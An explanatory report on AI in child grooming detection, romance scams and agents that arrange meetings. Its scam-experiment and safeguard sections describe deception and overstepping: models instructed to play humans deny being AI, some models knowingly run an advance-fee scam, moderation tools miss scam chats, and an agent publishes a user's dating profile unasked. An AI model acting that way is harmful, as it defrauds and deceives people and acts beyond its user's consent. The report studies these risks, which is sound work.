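The innocent chats were also unrealistically short, averaging 36 messages. The model that scored 0.489 raised about 40 false alarms over some 420,000 innocent messages, or about one per 10,000. At that rate, it would have about a one in six chance of flagging an innocent chat of 2,050 messages, the length of a typical grooming chat. This estimate is rough because false alarms may cluster in certain chats, and PANC has no full-length innocent chats to check it against. Both research teams stress the consequences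 of false accusations, and Vogt and colleagues say their models aren't ready for real use.

Better training data would help detection. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores federated learning, in which each device or company trains a copy of the model on its own chats and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This could let platforms train a shared model without sharing children's messages, but it doesn't protect the privacy of people whose chats the finished model reads.

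### What newer language models add

Large language models interpret text better than BERT does, so they can help detect grooming, but offenders can also ask them for help with grooming children.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for unsafe conversations that had passed the automatic chat filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. They recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games, about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. The model flagged 7,254 of 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. People then sorted the flagged material and found many messages related to grooming, along with bullying, sexual content and personal details. The filter mostly caught explicit words and missed harm that built up over a conversation.

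The figure of 7,254 covers every kind of unsafe talk and includes the model's mistakes, so it is not a count of grooming attempts. The recordings also show only public chat, whereas an offender would normally prefer private chat.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' own answers put children at greater risk, using 500 prompts in 12 categories. In some prompts a child confides in the model, and in others someone seeks help in manipulating, impersonating or tracking a child. A model fails if its answer makes harm easier to carry out or, with a child, deepens an unhealthy attachment. Failure rates across seven models ranged from 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) to 58.0% (GPT-5.4). GPT-5.5 did better overall than GPT-5.4 but still failed 47% of the prompts on online grooming and exploitation. A common mistake was to decline a request and then offer a "safer" alternative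 that was nearly as useful to an abuser.

The results need some caution, partly because a panel of three models graded the answers, with Claude Opus 4.6's grades weighted at 70%, and Claude models did well. However, the panel agreed with parents about as often as parents agreed with each other. A model that refused everything would pass almost perfectly, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model also refuses to help a worried parent or a teacher. It also uses single prompts, although grooming unfolds over many messages.

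The gap between 2.3% and 58% suggests that developers could fix much of this if they tried. Chatbot companies also have an unusual chance to act early, because they may see an offender's request for help before any child has received a message, whereas a messaging company sees the offender's words when the child does.

### Roblox's Sentinel

Roblox runs a grooming detector called Sentinel, unrelated to Match Group's database of the same name. According to Roblox (2025), the software takes one-minute snapshots of chat and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. It then measures whether the message lies closer to examples from users with a long clean record or to about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children.

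Sentinel never flags a user for a single message. It examines how a user's message scores are distributed over time, particularly their skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far towards the dangerous end. A user with two hundred friendly messages and four worrying ones would have a reassuring average, but the four would still raise the skewness. The measure also avoids penalising people merely for chatting a lot. Analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the users Sentinel flags.

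Roblox says that in the first half of 2025 its Sentinel software helped it send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. It attributes 35% of the cases it detected to Sentinel, which in many of them acted before anyone had complained.

The company hasn't published how many groomers Sentinel missed, how many users it flagged, or how many of those the analysts cleared, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent children's chats the analysts read for each report. In its notes for developers, the company says the software favours recall over precision, so most flags may well be wrong. That is sensible when a trained person checks each flag. Without such checks, the best model in the 2025 study would raise over half a million false alarms a day on Roblox's 6.1 billion messages.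 ROOST, a group that shares open-source safety tools, now offers Sentinel to other platforms, which may not have analysts like Roblox's former FBI agents to check the flags.

The 1,200 reports are also a small part of the more than 65,000 that Roblox sent to NCMEC in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). Unless Roblox sent nearly all of those in the second half of the year, Sentinel produced only a few per cent of them, and the 35% must refer to a narrower group of cases that the company hasn't defined.

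More reports don't necessarily protect more children. NCMEC complained to the committee in March 2026 that millions of reports from technology companies lacked basic information. In a letter to the committee that May, Roblox acknowledged that some of its reports had named bystanders as victims and said it had changed its reporting threshold to reduce "noise". NCMEC has since said that the companies' submissions improved significantly.

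The REPORT Act, a 2024 law, requires platforms to report the enticement of children, according to Sen. Jon Ossoff's office, but a conversation can move to another platform before it reaches that point. Roblox said in an April 2026 letter that it probably couldn't report an exploiter to NCMEC if all they did on Roblox was suggest moving to another service, although the suggestion breaks its rules. So the last sign Roblox can see may be too weak to report, and the next company sees a chat between two people who already know each other.

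The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) mentions an Iowa lawsuit alleging that an adult predator kidnapped and raped a 13-year-old girl after she was introduced to him on Roblox. Roblox says that no system is perfect and that it designs its service to be as safe as possible by default. It also blocks image sharing in chat and tries to stop users from exchanging contact details.

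### Friend suggestions

If a company's own software introduces an adult to a child, the company can act before there is any message to read. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, after investigators had opened accounts in the names of fictional children. A version of the complaint made public in January 2024 quotes an employee's message about People You May Know, Facebook's friend-suggestion feature. The employee wrote that in past investigations the feature had contributed to up to 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors. Another employee asked why the company hadn't simply turned it off between adults and children.

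The "up to 75%" figure comes from an internal message, not a published study, and covers only the cases Meta had investigated. A 2019 internal document about Instagram, which Meta also owns, provides similar evidence. According to the document, minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as groomers, compared with 7% of those recommended to adults in general. The US Federal Trade Commission presented the document in 2025 in its competition case against Meta.

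If the feature learns from people's earlier choices, as Hinge's algorithm does, it will presumably suggest more children to an adult who already follows many, even if nobody designed it to favour groomers.

Meta has replied that the state quotes selectively and ignores the company's safety work, pointing to measures such as hiding teenagers' accounts from adults who have behaved suspiciously. In a letter to the Senate, Meta also said that it sends NCMEC more reports than any of its peers, and that this reflects good detection rather than a worse problem. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict covered far more than friend suggestions, so it doesn't show what the jurors thought of that feature.

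To hide children from suspicious adults, Meta has to predict which adults are suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong. It could avoid that prediction by never suggesting any child to any adult. Little would be lost, because an aunt or a football coach could still search for the child by name. This rule depends on reliable ages, because it fails when children claim to be adults or adults claim to be children. Roblox addresses this by requiring an age check before users can chat and limiting chat between age groups. Age checks also make errors and collect sensitive data, but they affect each user once, whereas scanning affects every message.

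### Scanning private messages in the EU

Sentinel can work because Roblox can read its users' chats. The dispute over private messaging is about whether other companies should be able, or required, to do the same.

EU privacy law generally forbids messaging companies to inspect users' messages, so companies need an exception to search them for child abuse. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026, and governments then moved to bring it back (Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026)). The new interim law, Regulation 2026/1881, dates from July and runs until 3 April 2028. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that the law lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily while the EU negotiates permanent rules.

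The European Commission's original 2022 version of the permanent proposal, which critics call Chat Control, included scanning encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. They still disagree about whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming as well as known abuse images, and whether a judge must approve it. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the central disagreement is that the governments want to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while the European Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects only. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats. The governments' representatives were due to settle a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next round is on 8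 December.

The case for scanning is that many children never tell anyone about the abuse. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, attributed a fall in reports to reduced reporting by a few platforms and to end-to-end encryption, which "blinds companies" to exploitation. When Facebook stopped scanning in Europe in December 2020 because of an earlier gap in the law, NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, though the abuse presumably did not fall with them. But most such reports concern images, so the drop is weak evidence about grooming.

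*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Their concern applies more strongly to detecting grooming than to detecting known images. Hash-matching, which finds known images, is rarely wrong, but software that looks for grooming has to interpret private conversations and will often misread them. Teenagers, whom the rules are meant to protect, would be among those wrongly flagged, because their flirting can look much like grooming.

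Requiring a judge's approval would spare most of those people, but somebody would have to suspect the offender first. If 35% of Roblox's cases came from proactive detection, according to its figures, a rule that waited for a complaint might miss up to about a third of cases on a similar service, though some of the children in those cases would have complained later.

A detector could also run on the child's own phone, where messages are readable even if the service encrypts them. Vogt and colleagues tested a version small enough for this, and it performed only modestly worse. Sending its alarms to a company or the police would defeat much of the purpose of encryption. If the phone only showed the child a private warning, nobody else would read the chat, and a false alarm would only briefly annoy the child. Apple already does something similar for children's accounts by blurring nude pictures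 on the device. A child who already has doubts about the adult may heed the warning, but the arrest cases suggest that a child who is attached to the adult may ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues are studying what such a child could do next. They showed 51 parents and 23 teenagers ten invented grooming scenarios and asked them for a risky and a safe reply to each. The safe replies included setting limits, refusing directly, showing awareness of the danger and finding a way out of the conversation, and they became firmer as the scenarios came closer to a meeting. Nobody has tested whether these replies stop a real offender. A warning could still suggest such replies when the child has to answer, without anyone having to identify the offender first.

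## Romance scams run by language models: a seven-day experiment

Criminals also build trust slowly with adults, usually to take their money. In romance-baiting, a scammer poses as someone's friend or lover for weeks or months, then draws them into a fake investment. The scam is better known as pig butchering, a name many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. The physical harm is mostly to the workers who write the messages, many of whom gangs hold in guarded compounds. In related frauds, gangs send couriers to victims' homes to collect cash or gold.

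In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could do the befriending in a romance scam. They interviewed people who had worked in the scam industry. Then they had volunteers chat with two partners for a week, without telling the volunteers that one was a model.

### What the insiders described

Between 2022 and 2025 the team spoke to 145 insiders and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample.

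The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the Line, they build trust through daily messages. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and press the victim to put more and more money into a fake trading platform. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which are scripted and mostly text. Gressel and colleagues treat that figure as the share of the industry's labour that a model could replace, though it comes from a single division.

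All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their wording and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Some gangs had automated the opening messages, but nobody described software running a whole relationship. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

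### The experiment

The team recruited 36 volunteers from a university community in India and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. Ten of those 32 dropped out, leaving 14 women and 8 men who lived in or came from 12 countries. They believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each.

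One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in tactics from real scammers' playbooks. The other was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. Both played a character of the opposite sex to the participant, followed a similar plan for the week and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

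Afterwards, the participants rated both partners on statements from three published questionnaires, which cover emotional trust and reliability, trust in online conversations, and feelings of connection. The researchers averaged each participant's answers into an overall trust score for each partner. They then compared the two scores with a paired t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

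The model scored higher than the human overall (p = 0.007), on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were not significant at the 0.05 level. Participants sent the model 70–80% of their messages. The model's request about the app had a compliance rate of 46%, compared with 18% for the human's. A few participants suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them persuaded themselves otherwise.

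### How much the 46% means

With 22 participants, those percentages are 10 people and 4 people. Everyone received both requests, so only the people who agreed to one and not the other help compare the two. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people favoured the model and none favoured the human, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the two groups didn't overlap, the split was 10 to 4, and that probability is about 18%. The trust scores are firmer evidence than the compliance rates.

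The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app that its character had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project. The better story may explain some of the gap. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had reason to think that a university backed their recommendations, an advantage that a stranger on a dating app doesn't have.

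The human partners were also not scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked months of practice and the desperation of people who face beatings for missing a target. Workers in scam compounds can now also write with ChatGPT, so it would have been fairer to compare the agent with a person using a model. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* is careful about this, but some papers that cite it overstate the result. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) calls it "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators", which a study of 22 volunteers and some briefly trained university staff can't establish.

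Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The researchers couldn't ethically ask for money, and they don't present 46% as a forecast of losses. This limitation matters less than it might seem, because a gang would automate the week-long conversation first, and the insiders said that gangs hand the victim to a senior human for the Sinker.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion well. A model kept up a human character for a week with people who mostly used or knew of chatbots, and they trusted it at least as much as they trusted a trained amateur. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it could also mean that people readily notice the signs once told to look. Both models in the agent are now several generations old.

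The ethics board approved the deception because telling participants beforehand would have ruined the comparison. The researchers screened volunteers for distress and read the chats twice a day. At the end, they told everyone the truth and let them delete their data. They recorded no cases of distress, though one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Giving people a friend who turned out not to be real is a mild version of what the scam does. I think the one-week limit and the ban on romance made that acceptable, but they also mean the study can't show whether a model could keep someone engaged for three months. The team has withheld the agent's code and told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the findings in August 2025.

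### Why the safeguards didn't react

The researchers also asked three companies' models five questions such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each, while the models were instructed to play a human. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI. Big sis Billie also falsely claimed to be human, without any human fraudster involved.

The researchers then tested three tools that developers use to screen text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and had experts check a sample. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. None of the tools flagged any conversation for the right reason. Llama Guard did detect 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and demands.

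The 0% detection rate is less alarming than it sounds because OpenAI's and Google's tools look for abusive language and weren't designed to catch fraud. The test conversations also covered only the Hook and the Line, the stages before scammers try to extract money, when most messages look like ordinary friendly chat. A filter that flagged these messages would also flag most conversations between new friends.

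That also explains why other researchers have found safeguards more effective. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute had fourteen models advise a would-be criminal on romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft. Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use. Versions whose safety training had been removed gave ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% across all the models. The fraud was evident in these requests, but it isn't in a request to be a warm and attentive friend.

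Current models don't reliably refuse to take part in fraud, even when it is obvious. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, who paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly agreed to take payment on delivery, which protected the buyer, while Kimi K3 took the money in 93% of the conversations it didn't abandon. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised the scam and went ahead anyway. Because the buyers were language models, the payment rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay, but the differences between sellers show that a model's willingness to run the scam depends a lot on its developer.

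Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. A month-long romance scam that cost a thousand times as much as one conversation would come to $15, and victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars. The insiders' reason for not automating was probably already weak when they gave it, and it is weaker now.

### AI in working scams

The best-documented case is a fake dating agency that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait". The network, very likely based in Cambodia, paid for social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT, along with some automated accounts, pressed them into making larger and larger payments. OpenAI banned the accounts and thinks the network was probably defrauding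 hundreds of people a month. It based that estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify it.

So a gang had automated its first contact with victims and used people for the later stages, much as Gressel's insiders described. OpenAI thinks the paid advertisements were a key driver of engagement and that AI-written content was not decisive by itself, but it has an interest in that conclusion and admits that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. ChatGPT wrote the text of those advertisements and wrote and translated many of the messages that pressed victims to pay. The network also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, update the website and write daily reports on each victim.

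In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network, which mixed romance with investment and gambling scams. OpenAI had found it through a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic said in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was offering Claude and other models for writing romance-scam messages. Meta said the same month that WhatsApp had closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in half a year, and that one Cambodian operation had used ChatGPT for its opening texts.

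None of this evidence measures how much AI adds to what the gangs steal. Measuring it would require comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't, and if every insider now uses ChatGPT, there may be no gangs left that don't. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. But the estimate leaves out scammers the company hasn't noticed, and one scammer's session can reach many victims.

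### The workers in the compounds

Many of the people sending the messages are themselves victims who answered an online job advertisement, travelled abroad and were locked in scam compounds. The UN human rights office's report *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026) cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, with about three-quarters of the compounds in the Mekong region. Its researchers interviewed 19 survivors, all of whom had suffered or seen mistreatment amounting to torture. They described working days of 16 hours or more and beatings for teams that missed their targets.

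A July statement by the EU and the UN's crime office also gives a figure of more than 300,000 for Southeast Asia, according to CDE Almería's *UNODC and the EU warn of rising human trafficking for criminal activities* (2026). The UN's migration agency says the victims come from over 80 countries (UN News, 2026). These numbers agree, but they probably draw on the same underlying estimates, and nobody has been able to count the people inside. The money lost is just as hard to count. AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026) gives a UN estimate of at least US$88 billion lost in Asia-Pacific in 2025 to scams of every kind.

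If a model can write the messages, a gang needs fewer captives. Ling Li, one of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that models may eventually take over the later steps of the scam too. Gangs have another reason to switch, because police can't raid a rented server the way they can raid a compound. According to UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to others, so a small gang may soon be able to buy the software instead of building it.

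The workers would not necessarily go free if chatbots replaced them, because the gangs also make money from them directly. The UN human rights office describes people sold from one compound to another, and families who received ransom demands of $30,000 or more, sometimes with a video call showing the captive being tortured. Gangs also force workers to open bank accounts for laundering money, which a chatbot can't do for them, and force some into prostitution.

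AI can also make each captive more profitable. Tech Policy Press recounts that one former worker told the Associated Press he had used AI tools to target about 50,000 people in a month. Gangs also use AI to monitor their workers. In 2023, the UN human rights office estimated that around 220,000 people were being held in Myanmar and Cambodia. That estimate covers fewer countries than the 300,000 estimate, so comparing them doesn't prove that the number of captives has grown, but it also doesn't suggest that ChatGPT has started to reduce it.

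I expect the coercion to shift towards ransom, bank accounts and sexual exploitation before it shrinks. Raids alone won't prevent that. The UN report describes centres that reopened elsewhere with new recruits soon after being raided. It also describes how people released by the police faced detention, fines and sometimes prosecution for the scams they had been forced to run.

### Couriers, and a killing in Ohio

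Romance-baiting gangs mostly take payment in cryptocurrency. Scammers who pose as officials or technical support staff often want cash or gold, which someone has to collect in person. The FBI warned in January 2024 that such courier scams had cost Americans over $55 million between May and December 2023.

On 25 March 2024, callers told William Brock, an 81-year-old man in South Charleston, Ohio, that a relative was in jail. They demanded $12,000 and threatened him. Then someone booked an Uber driver to collect a package from his house. The driver, Lo-Letha Hall, was 61 and knew nothing about the calls. Brock thought she was one of the people threatening him, held her at gunpoint and shot her when she tried to leave. She died, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

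Public accounts of the case describe ordinary phone calls and mention no AI. The only software involved was Uber's dispatch system, which sent Hall as it would have sent a driver to any other pickup. Cheap automated calls could make such cases more common, though, because every frightened person who agrees to pay means another visit by a courier, who may know as little about the scam as Hall did.

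### Where someone could step in

Model providers can act earliest, before a victim has received anything. Squire's results show that developers can train models to refuse, or to steer a deal towards something safe. It would also help if hosted models never denied being an AI to someone who sincerely asked, whatever their instructions. Most of the people who had doubts in the seven-day study might then have been told the truth. But bans hinder gangs without stopping them, because gangs can move to models they run themselves. Kimi K3, which did worst in Squire's test, has downloadable weights.

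A messaging company can see the relationship develop only if it can read the chats. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the *PreScam* benchmark from real scam reports and found that models pick up some cues but struggle to follow how the risk grows from message to message. Scams, like grooming, are also rare among all conversations, so even an accurate detector would flag many innocent ones. Companies can do better by looking at accounts, since a new one that writes to thousands of strangers stands out even if nobody reads its messages. There is some evidence that strict rules work. A survivor told Gressel's team that WeChat's rules had pushed the scammers to move their targets to other apps, though this protects WeChat's users only until they follow the scammer.

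People can also send a suspicious message somewhere for a second opinion, which works even when messages are encrypted, though someone in love with the scammer is unlikely to do so. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a tool for this on the messaging app LINE, in which GPT-4o judges how far a possible scam has progressed.

I think banks are in the best position to detect these scams. They get involved late, but a large first payment to a stranger or a crypto exchange is far rarer and more suspicious than a friendly message, so alarms about payments will be right much more often than alarms about messages. In 2019, researchers at Virginia Tech tested a training course for bank staff run by AARP, an American organisation for older people. Trained staff saved customers about sixteen times as much money as untrained staff. Britain has required banks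 to reimburse most victims of fraudulent transfers since October 2024, which gives banks a reason to look for fraud. The hardest cases are customers who insist the payment is genuine. Singapore passed a law in 2025 that lets the police order a bank to temporarily restrict such a customer's account, which is a serious intrusion because the customer may be right.

The same banks could stop many courier scams, because the victim usually has to withdraw the cash or pay for the gold first. A delivery company knows only that somebody wants a parcel collected, but it could message the person at the pickup address, ask them to confirm that they know who ordered the collection, and warn them that courts and police never send drivers for money. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. In Hall's case, such a message would have reached Brock from someone other than the callers and might have told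 him that the woman outside was only a driver.

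## AI agents that arrange meetings and hire people for errands

Lo-Letha Hall drove to William Brock's house because Uber's software sent her a request from someone she never saw. AI agents can now make such requests. Thongbue Wongbandue and Jonathan Gavalas, who were talking to chatbots, had to make their journeys themselves, but an agent can write to strangers, share its user's calendar or address, book a table, and pay somebody to go somewhere. The user may first learn of a meeting from a calendar entry, and the other person may not know that software arranged it, or for whom.

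### A bicycle sale, step by step

Suppose Ana tells her agent to sell her bicycle this week for at least $300. She has connected the agent to her email, her calendar and a classified-ads site. Ben replies to the ad.

| What Ana's agent does | Whose consent it assumes |
|---|---|
| Posts the advertisement with her photographs | Ana's, to whatever the pictures show of her home |
| Answers Ben's questions in her name | Ben's, to dealing with software that he may take for Ana |
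| Reads her calendar and offers Thursday at six | Ana's, to telling a stranger when she will be in |
| Sends her address | Ana's, and that of anyone who lives with her |
| Accepts a confirmation written by Ben's own agent | Ben's, to an appointment he may not have read |
| Agrees that Ben's brother can come instead | Ana's, to meeting somebody else |

If Ana sold the bicycle without an agent, she would go through the same steps but decide each one herself. If Ben's messages seemed odd, she could suggest meeting in a supermarket car park instead of at her home. Here she gave the agent a single instruction and it inferred the rest, so she opens the door without having read any of the conversation.

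Most such sales would go well. But the address matters more than anything else in the table, because Ben will still know where Ana lives even if she takes down the advertisement or cancels the appointment.

### Dating profiles that people didn't make

In February 2026 Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, discovered that his AI agent was trying to find him a romantic partner. He used OpenClaw, a tool that people download, connect to a model such as ChatGPT, and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, he had told the agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. It made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents seek partners for their users, and began screening candidates. Luo wanted to find love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

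AFP also found that the site's third "most wanted" profile used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account with her pictures. If so, checking the account holder's identity might have prevented the impersonation. That check wouldn't have helped Luo, who was the real account holder and needed his agent to ask him before it published a profile.

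MoltMatch's agents could only swipe, match, message and send tips, but they could agree on a date by message. AFP did not report any meetings, and Luo had no matches.

Many people use AI in dating in a more limited way, asking a chatbot to draft messages that they send themselves. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes a student who would not reply to a potential partner if she knew that AI had written his messages. Someone like her who replies without knowing this has agreed to a conversation she would otherwise have refused. If an agent handles the man's whole side of the exchange, she could agree to meet him even though he has never read anything she wrote.

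### Matchmakers that set the time and place

Several startups now arrange dates for their users, whereas Hinge leaves that to its members. Known launched in San Francisco in February 2026, according to KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*. If both people accept a match, Known chooses the time and place, according to Global Dating Insights' *AI voice based dating app Known raises 10 million*. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how one user, Marie Lansley, talked to Known's AI voice for about 15 minutes and received a match weeks later, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay $15 to meet him. The company says users have accepted half of the dates it proposed.

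Ditto does something similar for students. They describe what they want to a chatbot, and every Wednesday at 7 p.m. Ditto texts them a match and a planned itinerary, according to Hod, a reporter who followed one pair to their date in San Francisco's Japantown. Once both people have decided to meet, Ditto sends them a plan. KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'* gives the co-founder's example, a café at 6 p.m. on Saturday.

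These services handle consent better than Ana's agent did, since both people agree in advance to meet in public. Amata, another matchmaking app, advertises that its AI books a table in a "safe, central location". But users lose the conversation beforehand, which gives people a chance to notice something wrong or look a person up. Amata promises to cut the "digital small talk", and Known has no chat in its app, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026). I wouldn't put too much weight on this loss, because chatting beforehand gave Stephen Matthews's dates little warning.

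Hunch says it verifies the photos on every profile, while Sitch says its staff review every profile. A photo check alone wouldn't have excluded Matthews.

A company that books the table for a date has one big advantage over Hinge, because it knows who was due to meet whom, where and when. It could message both people the next morning and divide the number of assault reports by the number of dates. Match Group's safety team couldn't tell the public how likely a date was to end in harm, but a small matchmaker could publish that figure from its first year. The matchmaker would also find it harder than Hinge to argue in court that it had only displayed what users wrote.

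Known's co-founder says the $15 fee reduces no-shows. Some of those no-shows would have been people with second thoughts, so a safer design would refund anyone who cancels because they feel uneasy.

### What people and programs post on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 as a marketplace where agents can hire people for jobs that software can't do. Nearly 600,000 workers had registered within weeks, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. The company now advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*. According to the homepage, the hirer sets the task, place and required proof, then picks a worker or lets an agent pick one. The marketplace holds the payment until the hirer approves the proof. In its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the company also mentions trials such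 as an AI-managed laundromat.

The errands tend to be small. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, mentions checking whether a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks thirsty.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The marketplace gives posters different identifiers depending on whether they use the website or connect a program, and 99 of the listings (32.7%) came from programs. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. A person can also run a script, so the 99 may not all be the work of autonomous agents. The marketplace labelled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, which means at least 96 of the listings from programs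 carried that label.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Nearly half (48.5%) required the worker to do something in the physical world. Photographs were the most common proof after written confirmation, at 37.1%, and 30.9% of the listings required proof of the worker's identity. Seventy-two listings labelled the poster as an agent or bot. Three-quarters of those involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings labelled human. YeckehZaare doesn't treat that difference as confirmed, because the labels are unverified and the 72 listings came from only 20 display names.

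Nobody knows how many of these errands AI agents ordered. The February study counted posts submitted through programs, regardless of who was behind them, and the May study counted labels that posters may have chosen themselves.

A few listings show how a meeting could go wrong. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes one in which an agent asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. This was probably a demonstration or a joke, but anyone who read it could learn where David would be standing and when. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a more worrying listing, which required a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. They don't report whether an agent posted it or whether anyone accepted.

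None of these studies and reports documents an injury, theft or assault at a meeting that an agent arranged, but that is only mildly reassuring. Both studies of RentAHuman examined advertisements, so they couldn't show what happened when a worker arrived. The market was also small. YeckehZaare's searches returned 980 RentAHuman listings, more than half already cancelled, when the site had hundreds of thousands of registered workers. And a worker who was robbed on an errand might never learn that an AI agent had ordered the errand, in which case the police report wouldn't mention one.

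### When no worker can see the purpose

An agent can break a goal into several errands and give each to a different worker. JURIST's commentator worries that somebody could use this to track another person's movements through errands that each look harmless. Criminals have long told their helpers as little as possible, as in Hall's case, but until now a person had to plan the errands, recruit the helpers and combine the results. If an agent does this, the user may be the only human who knows the aim, and if the agent has misunderstood its instructions, perhaps no human does.

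Even when someone gets hurt, the user may have asked for something lawful. The company that provides the model may not have known what this user's agent was doing. The maker of the agent software may have seen nothing if, as with OpenClaw, the software runs on the user's own equipment. The marketplace would have seen a few ordinary-looking listings, and the worker would have seen one.

Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines that nobody fully controls. Criminal law deals well enough with a user who intends the crime. Under the innocent agent rule, a person who uses an unknowing helper to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. In an old English case, a man gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who did not know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but did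 not convict her. An organiser who divides a crime into errands is therefore still guilty, though harder to find.

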